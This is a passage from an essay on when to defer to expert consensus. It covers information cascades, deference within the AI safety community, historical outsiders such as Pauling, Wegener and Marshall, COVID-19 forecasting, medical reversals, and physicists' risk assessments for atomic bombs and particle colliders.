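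Everyone in the cascade behaves sensibly, but the group ignores nearly all of its evidence. With these numbers, it settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. If all hundred people had reported their own evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in ten thousand. A newcomer sees a near-unanimous consensus and cannot tell that it rests on two or three people's evidence.

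A milder version happens whenever people report their all-things-considered credences as if they were personal ones. In Lewis's example, Adam's personal credence is 80 percent and Beatrice's is 40. Out of modesty, Beatrice moves to 60 and reports that to Charlie, whose own view is 40. The average of the three personal views is about 53 percent, but Charlie averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60. Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60 already includes it. Lewis recommends telling other people your personal credence and using your all-things-considered credence for your decisions.

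Another problem with universal deference is that people who only defer never discover when the experts are wrong. Lewis compares them to investors in index funds, who can buy the whole market cheaply because others price each share. Sumner describes a way to avoid this problem. Sumner argues for a minority view in macroeconomics, as a "worker ant" who nudges the profession towards the truth, but says that a dictator should still follow the consensus. That division suits AI safety well, because a researcher can spend years arguing that most economists are wrong about growth without asking a government to base policy on that view.

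Lewis complained in 2017 that people in the communities around AI safety encouraged one another to disagree with outside experts, but deferred heavily to a few leaders of their own. In 2025, a researcher started a debate about this problem on the forum LessWrong. The researcher had been working on decision theory in 2016 and used to justify this with a long argument about how understanding rational agents would help people control AI. The researcher now thought the real reasons were that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and the researcher knew some mathematics. The researcher also thought that because many others had deferred in the same way, the field had put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing people not to build dangerous AI. Some deference seemed unavoidable to the researcher, since each of the big questions could take a whole career,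 so the main request was that people admit to it. If someone says "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does", listeners can examine Yudkowsky's reasons and will know not to count the view as an independent opinion.

Another participant thought that admitting to deference was not enough. This participant said that people planning careers in AI risk could have studied the main strategic questions first, and that several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgments had looked wrong at the time. The participant also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining strategic considerations but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had mistaken the first skill for the second. The first researcher replied that Yudkowsky was still the best strategic thinker on the subject, and that the problem was the harm from deferring even to the best.

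It is hard to establish whether the field neglected public persuasion, since nobody can rerun the decade with a different division of effort. But the request for openness does not depend on the answer. Another commenter pointed out that people can give the cause of a belief and the best argument for it separately, as in "I believe this because my colleagues do, and here is the strongest case I know." This takes almost no effort, and it lets a listener count the colleagues' opinion only once. Studying the questions for yourself takes much more, and a newcomer cannot do it for all of them. It makes most sense for the question that a person's own work depends on, where an inherited mistake could waste years.

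## Outsiders against a consensus: vitamin C, continental drift, ulcers and COVID-19

People who reject a consensus often point to earlier outsiders who turned out to be right. Continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers are favourite examples, and some people in AI safety add their own community's early alarm about COVID-19. These disputes are easy to judge now that we know how they ended. Someone deciding whom to believe in a current dispute doesn't know how it will end, so we should ask what an onlooker could have known while each of these was still going on.

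### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Pauling, the standard example of an epistemic trespasser, published a popular book in 1970 arguing that large daily doses of vitamin C prevent colds. Part of his evidence was a Swiss trial in which skiers who took a gram a day caught fewer colds than those given a placebo. Later trials, with more than 11,000 participants in total, found that a daily supplement does not prevent colds except in people under heavy physical strain, such as marathon runners, soldiers and skiers like those in the Swiss trial. It does shorten colds by about 8 percent in adults.

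His claim about cancer was bolder. *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* recounts that the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron and a colleague gave high doses to 50 patients with advanced cancer and saw several respond. Cameron and Pauling then compared 100 treated patients with 1,000 earlier patients, and reported that the treated patients lived about four times as long. But they had not randomly assigned patients to the two groups. If Cameron started the vitamin at an earlier stage of the disease than when other doctors judged the comparison patients untreatable, his patients would have seemed to live longer even if the vitamin had no effect. Some of his patients may also have been deficient in vitamin C before treatment.

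According to *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, Pauling and Cameron applied to the US National Institutes of Health for money to run randomised trials, and the agency rejected every application. The Mayo Clinic eventually ran two placebo-controlled trials of 10 grams of vitamin C a day by mouth, and neither found a benefit. Pauling objected that many patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had weakened their immune systems. The second trial enrolled patients who had not had chemotherapy, but he objected that the doctors had stopped the vitamin too soon. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* describes a bitter public quarrel between Pauling and Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic, with accusations of misconduct and incompetence on both sides.

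A better objection, which became clear later, is that the Mayo trials did not test quite the same treatment. Cameron's patients had injections for up to ten days before switching to oral doses, and vitamin C reaches much higher levels in the blood when injected than when swallowed. Researchers have since gone back to the injected form, with mixed results, and it is not an established cancer treatment.

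An onlooker in the late 1970s could have known that cancer specialists had not yet tested Pauling's claim, so their dismissal was weaker evidence than usual. But the onlooker could also have known that the claim rested on a kind of comparison that often misleads, and that most proposed cancer treatments fail. After the second Mayo trial, in 1985, an onlooker had little justification for believing that the vitamin C pills people were taking worked against cancer.

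### Alfred Wegener and the moving continents

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, similar fossils and rock formations are found on both sides of the Atlantic, and rocks in cold places show signs that the climate there was once warm.

As Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*, the older theory already had problems. Many geologists had believed that the earth was shrinking as it cooled, wrinkling its surface into mountains while parts of old continents collapsed to become ocean floor. But the folds in the Alps implied far more shrinkage than was possible, and the discovery of radioactive heat undermined the idea of a steadily cooling earth. Gravity measurements also showed that mountains float on denser rock, so continents could not simply turn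 into ocean floor.

Wegener's own case had two weaknesses. According to Trefil, the main objections were that no force could move a continent and that the data might not support him. Wegener suggested forces from the earth's rotation and the tides, but these were far too weak. He also calculated from old longitude readings that Greenland was moving west by about 20 metres a year. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* (1939) quotes the director of the Danish survey, whose staff measured one spot in 1927 and again in 1936 with better instruments and found practically no movement. Continents move 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so Wegener's figure was at least 200 times too high.

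According to Oreskes, the usual explanation for the rejection, that Wegener had no mechanism, is false, because the British geologist Arthur Holmes soon supplied one. Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust and that these carry the continents, which is close to the modern account. Oreskes blames the fierce American reaction on earlier commitments. American geologists thought good science should weigh several hypotheses and stay close to observations, and Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory and then looked for support. His theory also conflicted with a model of how the crust floats that had worked very well in the United States. In 1933 two American geologists explained the matching fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, although the fossils were the only evidence for the bridges.

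Historians still argue about this. Pellegrini (2019) cites others who think geologists hesitated to accept the idea because they could not test it rigorously and lacked a convincing mechanism. That view seems partly compatible with Oreskes's, since Holmes had proposed a mechanism that nobody could observe.

Observations of the seafloor settled the matter in the 1960s. When lava cools, it records the direction of the earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. If new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the rock on each side of a ridge should carry matching magnetic stripes, and the width of each stripe should equal the spreading rate multiplied by the time between reversals. The last reversal was about 780,000 years ago, so a ridge that spreads at 2 centimetres a year on each side should have a central stripe reaching about 16 kilometres each way. Scientists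 found the predicted stripes in data funded by the US Navy, and by 1966 they had confirmed the hypothesis. Within a few years the whole field had accepted plate tectonics, more than 35 years after Wegener's death in 1930.

An onlooker at the time could have noticed that the consensus against drift was mostly American. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes (1999) found that European geologists were more receptive, and the South African Alexander du Toit published a long defence of drift in 1937. The Americans shared training and assumptions, so their agreement reflected fewer independent opinions than it seemed to. An onlooker in 1930 could reasonably have given drift roughly even odds, but could not have justified certainty.

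### Marshall, Warren and the ulcer bacterium

Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that excess acid caused ulcers and that stress made them worse. They assumed that bacteria could not live in the stomach for long. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training there, joined him in 1981. They studied 100 patients and reported in 1984 that nearly everyone with an ulcer carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

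Marshall and Warren were outsiders only in a weak sense. They were little known and worked far from the main centres of research, but Warren had trained to examine this kind of tissue, and both used ordinary medical methods. The Australian gastroenterologists' society rejected Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, but specialists in a related group of bacteria let him present the findings in Brussels that year.

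Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984, and his stomach became inflamed. This was good evidence that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach but weak evidence about ulcers, since he did not get one. Doctors also had reasonable doubts about the 1984 report, because many people without ulcers carry the bacterium too, and it might just have been colonising tissue that something else had damaged.

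Treatment trials could separate these possibilities. In a trial that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84 percent of the healed patients who still had the bacterium and 21 percent of those who no longer had it. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, doctors gave every patient an acid-reducing drug and randomly chose half to receive antibiotics as well. Ulcers returned in 8 percent of the patients given antibiotics and 86 percent of the others. An expert panel at the National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

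Official advice therefore changed about ten years after the first full report and six years after the first good trial. Some patients had needless operations during that delay, but it hardly amounts to persecution. An observer in 1984 had reason to think the theory was plausible and cheap to test, and by 1988 that it was probably right.

### Early warnings about COVID-19

The rationalists are a loose community of bloggers and readers interested in how to reason well, and many work on AI risk or write about it. On 17 February 2020 Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets ought to react to an obviously looming pandemic. Most who replied thought markets should be panicking, but most also decided to trust the markets. Jacob Falkovich recounts this in Putanumonit's *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), which appeared on 27 February and became the community's best-known warning. Falkovich claimed no expertise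 in viruses but had sold a tenth of a stock portfolio, and urged readers to store food and medicine. On 2 March the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave similar advice in Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), but asked readers not to let it overrule government agencies or common sense.

A writer called Yarrow argues in *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early* that the LessWrong community's foresight is a myth. The *New York Times* reported on 2 February that many leading infectious-disease experts expected a pandemic. On 25 February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told Americans to prepare for severe disruption, and San Francisco declared an emergency. Falkovich's warning reached LessWrong three days later.

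"Myth" is a little harsh, because a search of one forum misses what people said on Twitter and in private, and the news site Vox was still mocking Silicon Valley's worries on 13 February. But Yarrow is right about the comparison with experts, which matters most for deference. The rationalists were ahead of many journalists, officials and investors, yet the experts in the *Times* had warned about the virus 15 days before Yudkowsky's question, so anyone who deferred to those experts would have been worried sooner.

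Other experts were less alarmed. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher and superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), later listed his own early mistakes in *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* and gave as one excuse that most other experts had agreed with him. On 20 February a group of superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Alexander cites this forecast in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, on Slate Star Codex, and concludes that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict. He thinks the people who responded well were no better at estimating the odds, but saw that even a 10 percent chance of disaster called for action.

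This seems right, and it weakens the episode as an argument against deferring. Falkovich estimated that a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost $100, so an onlooker could have accepted a fairly low probability from the experts and still bought the food.

Gregory Lewis, the advocate of modesty, assessed effective altruism's response to COVID-19 in an April 2020 interview that Yarrow quotes. He thought that people in the movement, which overlaps with AI safety, had recognised the danger sooner than most non-experts. But he also thought they had rediscovered points from epidemiology textbooks and accused British officials of missing things that the government's scientific advisers had considered weeks earlier. When they were right about British policy, he said, it was by chance.

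### Masks and airborne spread

The rationalists have a stronger case on masks. On 29 February, the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective, and the CDC recommended them only for people who were ill or caring for someone ill. By 23 March, two LessWrong writers and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had challenged this advice. Alexander's *Face Masks* (2020), published on Slate Star Codex that day, reviewed the evidence and found that masks probably helped. The CDC began recommending cloth masks for everyone on 3 April.

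The evidence was less clear than this suggests. On 31 March Alexander warned in Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2020) that the only randomised trial of cloth masks, among hospital workers, had found that they probably did harm. Lewis cited the same trial but noted that many workers in its comparison group had worn medical masks, so nobody could tell whether cloth masks did harm or medical masks helped. Jason Abaluck and colleagues later promoted masks in villages in Bangladesh. Symptomatic infections fell by about 11 percent in villages that received surgical masks, but cloth masks had no clear effect.

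Alexander found that the CDC had been playing down masks for about ten years. He had expected to find instead that officials did so to save masks for hospitals, as many people suspect. He attributes the advice to medicine's habit of treating anything without good randomised trials as not working. That habit protects patients from quacks, but it is a poor guide when a precaution has little downside and the danger is growing quickly.

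The dispute over airborne spread was partly between two fields. On 28 March the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its advice reflected the view of infection-control specialists, who work to stop infections in hospitals. They believed the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, and usually counted anything larger than 5 micrometres as such a droplet. Aerosol scientists, who study how particles move through air, thought this boundary was far too low.

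The speed at which a small droplet falls through still air rises with the square of its diameter. A 5-micrometre droplet takes about 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres. A 20-micrometre droplet falls 16 times faster but still takes about two minutes, long enough for ordinary air currents to carry it across a room. The time drops to a few seconds only at around 100 micrometres. Droplets also dry out and shrink within a fraction of a second of leaving the mouth, so a mask can catch them more easily on the speaker than on the listener.

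Infection-control specialists had evidence against airborne spread. Early estimates suggested that each case infected about 2.6 other people, whereas a case of measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, can infect a dozen or more. Aerosol scientists answered that tuberculosis is airborne yet spreads slowly. They could also point to a choir practice in Washington state on 10 March, where one member was infected and 52 of the other 60 later fell ill. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO gradually did so.

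In *Track Records*, Huang uses the conflicting advice on masks as an example of how hard it is for a layperson to choose between experts. Dividing the question would have helped here. How long a droplet stays in the air is a matter of physics, and aerosol scientists had studied it directly. How much disease spreads through the air also depends on epidemiology. An onlooker could have believed the aerosol scientists on the first point and opened a window as a precaution while staying unsure about the second.

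### Who forecast the pandemic better

Anecdotes about who was right can't show whether experts as a group did better than other people. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared the two directly. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict four numbers for the end of the year. Participants also gave a range for each number that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. These were the median predictions, with "numerate laypeople" being the quarter who did best on a test of numeracy:

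| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts' forecasts were closer on every question, though their forecasts of deaths were only slightly closer and still far too low. The experts were also overconfident. Three of each person's four ranges should have contained the outcome, but on average only 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople.

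The study probably understates what the best specialists knew, because Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and the sample included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. But specialists could be badly wrong too. In mid-March, 18 American disease modellers estimated how many US cases there would be by 29 March, and even the highest estimates that 15 of them gave were too low.

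The laypeople in the study were not practised forecasters, and Recchia and colleagues caution that such forecasters might beat the experts. One group on the forecasting site Metaculus seems to have done so on several questions, but it did worse on the number of US deaths by the end of the year. In early May, the experts' median forecast was 256,000 and Metaculus users forecast 197,000. The actual number was about 380,000.

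Rationalists also tested their own forecasts. In April 2020 Alexander and two LessWrong users gave probabilities on the same 20 questions, most of them about the pandemic. *Mantic Monday*, on Alexander's later blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he and one of the others did worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question, and that the third did barely better. Twenty questions are too few to rank anyone, but the scores don't support the idea that rationalists could generally out-predict specialists.

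### The contrarians nobody remembers

Wegener is famous because he was right, and someone who proposed an equally bold but wrong theory in 1912 probably has no biography. Pauling is one of the few failed contrarians people remember, and he had two Nobel Prizes.

Invented numbers show how much this can distort the record. Suppose 1,000 outsiders challenge a consensus and ten of them are right. Historians cover eight of the ten who were right, but only five of the 990 who were wrong. A reader of the histories will find 13 outsiders, eight of them vindicated, and may conclude that outsiders are right about 60 percent of the time, when the true figure is 1 percent.

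Communities remember selectively in the same way. People who bought food in February 2020 tell the story for years, while people who prepared for an epidemic that stayed small soon forget. Tufekci, whom Alexander praises for warning about COVID-19 early, had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing a projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Both warnings may have been sensible at the time, but only the one about COVID-19 became well known as a success.

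A complete record would not remove every danger. Huang built a computer model in which scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin and can see exactly how well everyone else has predicted past tosses. When the scientists also adjusted their beliefs towards those of colleagues with the best records, the group became less accurate than when everyone relied on their own tosses, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few people. The model is very simple, but it gives a community a reason not to defer collectively to whoever was right about the last crisis.

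### How often accepted medical practices fail

Instead of relying on remembered cases, one can count how many of a defined set of accepted beliefs fail when tested. Medicine has the best data of this kind. In 2013 the physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues published a review of ten years of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles. According to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, 40 percent of the articles that re-examined an established practice found evidence against it. That came to 146 reversals, practices that turned out to be no better than their predecessors or than doing less.

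*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to two more journals and to later years. Of the 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices it found, 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. Of the trials of established practices, 396, or 24 percent, were reversals. The same calculation for cancer medicine, using the counts in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, gives 64 out of 495, or 13 percent.

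One example is surgery for torn knee cartilage, an operation that more than 465,000 Americans were having each year. A trial published in 2013 tested it on patients who also had knee arthritis. After six months, physical function scores had improved by 20.9 points among patients assigned to surgery and 18.5 points among those assigned to start with physical therapy, some of whom had gone on to have the operation. The difference could easily be due to chance.

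Some of the reversals are less convincing. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count regular mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because a large trial found no statistically significant reduction in deaths from breast cancer. But the trial's estimate was a 17 percent reduction, and its results were compatible with anything from 34 percent fewer deaths to 4 percent more. Since 2024 the US government's advisory panel on screening has recommended mammograms from the age of 40.

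The reviews did not classify the people who overturned these practices as insiders or outsiders. But a randomised trial in a leading medical journal requires hospitals, patients, ethical approval and a lot of money, so nearly all of these people must have been medical researchers. At least 64 percent of the trials in the larger review had no industry funding. On this evidence, medicine is often wrong about its own practices, and medical researchers discover most of the mistakes.

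A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that 13 to 40 percent of established treatments fail, among those that researchers doubted enough to test and whose results a leading journal published. This range probably overstates how often medical practices fail in general, because researchers have less reason to test the ones that plainly work. It is also weak evidence about physics or economics, where researchers test claims in other ways.

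It also isn't the chance that a particular critic is right. Most reversals show that a treatment adds nothing, which vindicates people who doubted the treatment but not people who promoted a different one. Even when a consensus is wrong, its critics may disagree about what should replace it. In the 1920s, Holmes, Reginald Daly and John Joly all argued correctly that continents move, but only Holmes was close to right about why. Daly thought they slid downhill under gravity, and Joly thought they moved during periods when the rock beneath them melted.

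## Physicists judging whether an experiment could destroy the world

Nobody can find out whether an experiment would destroy the world by trying it, as doctors can with a treatment that might fail, so everyone has to rely on calculations made beforehand. Physicists have made such calculations for the first atomic bombs and for particle colliders. Both times, almost nobody outside the field could check their work, and physicists in the field wanted to go ahead.

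### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did a quick calculation. He found the idea "incredibly unlikely", he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in detail. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test.

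They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, since the reaction can spread only if the gains are larger. To be safe, they overestimated the gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful plausible reaction. The losses come mainly from electrons, which break loose from their atoms in very hot air and give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the temperature rose, but never fell below about 1.6.

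That thin margin applies only above 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to about one million degrees. The hot region would also have to be large, because the fastest fusion products travel about 57 metres through air. By a rough calculation, heating a sphere of that radius to 100 billion degrees would take more than 20,000 megatons of energy, about a million times what the Trinity bomb released.

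Bethe trusted such calculations because they relied only on tested physics. The nuclei would collide at energies lower than those physicists already used in laboratories. Stars provided a rough check, since they contain the same elements at about 20 million degrees and burn slowly instead of exploding. But he also said physicists must do a new calculation before testing any improved bomb.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller sounded less certain. They left open a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite an ocean. Even if seawater had twenty times as much deuterium, its most easily fused form of hydrogen, it would take a 20-million-megaton explosion, 400,000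 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

### Compton's three in a million

The writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculations put the chance slightly lower than that. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article.

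There was probably no such calculation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report gives no probability and no way to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. Bethe had earlier blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton, but Kent thinks Compton probably did give her the figure, because he never corrected her.

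People who retell the story often get the number wrong. Horgan and a 2025 news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, both give one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times too high, although it calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe's wording grew firmer over the years. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1970s, after the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the worry and cited Compton's figure, Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe was right to reject the figure, but "impossible" here means impossible if the physics and the calculation are correct.

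### Strange matter and black holes

In 2000 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it would make strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A strangelet might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter until it had consumed the earth. The physicists Glashow and Wilson, quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), said this could happen only if strangelets existed, formed stable lumps and carried negative charge, and if RHIC could make them. They thought the first condition conceivable and the others unlikely.

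Because the theory of strange matter was unsettled, physicists looked for evidence that depended on it less. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the earth and the moon for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could make something that destroys planets, the moon should no longer exist.

The gap in the cosmic-ray argument is that whatever a cosmic ray makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so the products can be slow. A collider might therefore make a dangerous object that stays inside the earth, even though the same object made by a cosmic ray would fly through the moon.

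This gap mattered for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was about to start in 2008. According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted, but nobody has seen this happen. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if they did not evaporate.

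Giddings and Mangano first considered black holes with an electric charge. If cosmic rays had made such black holes, drag from the charge would have stopped them inside the earth or, if they were heavier, inside the sun. The earth and the sun still exist, so charged black holes are not a danger. A neutral black hole would meet almost no drag and pass through both, so they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are the remains of dead stars and are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes.

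The rest of the argument depends on how fast a trapped black hole would grow. In these theories, gravity is unusually strong below some crossover distance and normal beyond it. The greater this distance, the faster the black hole would swallow matter. If the distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the earth could not grow large within the solar system's natural lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. Every possible distance falls into at least one of these ranges. The conclusion is stronger because Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

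The physicists' safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider covers only the collision energies they considered. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) did a new analysis, *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, for a proposed machine with about seven times the collision energy.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation like this gives the chance of disaster if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

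P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, so P(X|A) is 0.000000001. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or about one in a million. The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

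A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Flaws would be more common than that, since many don't require retraction. One influential safety analysis for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about three in a thousand.

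Errors can enter through the underlying theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo test, the error was in the model. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

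Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their reassuring report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere at the same laboratory, eight years before Castle Bravo. The test does not refute their conclusion, because the bomb's designers were making a best estimate and were off by a factor of two to four, while even 15 megatons was more than a thousand times too little to heat the necessary volume of air. But overestimating the known reactions does not protect against an error caused by leaving one out.

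The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails, because nobody knows how to estimate it. With the other two figures unchanged, it makes a great difference:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million |
| 1 in ten | 1 in 10,000 |

This number should depend on how plausible the danger was before anyone argued for safety. If someone found a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless, people still wouldn't worry about dropping pencils. Strangelets deserve somewhat more worry because physicists have described how they could destroy the earth, but every condition for that would have to hold.

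A second argument also helps if it can still hold when the first fails. For example, the astronomical evidence in the black-hole analysis matters only if Hawking was wrong about evaporation. If two arguments each had a one in a hundred chance of failing and were independent, both would fail only once in 10,000 times. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the gain is smaller.

Very small probabilities therefore mean little as estimates of the overall risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be correct if the physics is right, but the chance that some part of the argument is wrong must be far greater. The LHC's safe operation since then doesn't show how small the risk was, because we would expect to survive whether it was one in a million or one in a billion.

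### Arguments for danger can be wrong too

Outsiders sometimes use this reasoning to dismiss expert reassurance, but it applies equally to their own arguments. Take an invented case in which an outsider argues that some technology has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The argument has ten independent premises, and the outsider is 90 percent sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the risk would otherwise be 2 percent, the overall risk is

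0.9 × 0.35 + 0.02 × 0.65,

or about 33 percent. If the outsider should be only 80 percent sure of each premise, which is easy to imagine in an unfamiliar field, the overall risk falls to about 11 percent.

In absolute terms, this self-doubt raises the physicists' estimate by only about one in a million, but lowers the outsider's by at least 57 percentage points. It leaves moderate estimates almost unchanged, such as when an expert calculation puts a risk at 10 percent and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The formula is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims near-certainty, but not a general reason to prefer an amateur's estimate to a specialist's.

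Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance they are right to raise the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

### What high stakes change

A one in a million risk of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Most people would ignore a one in a million risk to themselves, but a laboratory should not run an experiment with thousands of expected deaths. High stakes can therefore justify delaying a project or paying for another check, even though they don't make the catastrophe more likely. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can accept the 1 percent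 figure and still refuse the jump.

Physicists confused these two questions when they defended RHIC. A group writing for CERN used astronomical evidence to show that the chance of a strangelet disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million. They called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive, got 120 expected deaths, and argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd". A second group, writing for Brookhaven, first described a bound of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after Kent objected.

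Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. The Brookhaven group thought the theoretical arguments convincing even without these figures. But Kent is right that physicists have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable. Kent scales up a British safety rule for nuclear waste to get a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year on the risk of killing everyone. That may be too strict, since it takes little account of an experiment's benefits and few activities could be shown to meet it. An outsider can reasonably argue about the limit while deferring to physicists about strangelets.

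### Experts judging their own projects

The physicists who assessed RHIC and the LHC mostly belonged to the field that wanted to use them, and Mangano worked at CERN. Physicists would die in a catastrophe too, which protects the public against large risks that they recognise, but hardly at all against tiny ones. A physicist may gain a career from the experiment, and a one in a billion risk of death is trivial to any individual, far smaller than the risk of driving to work.

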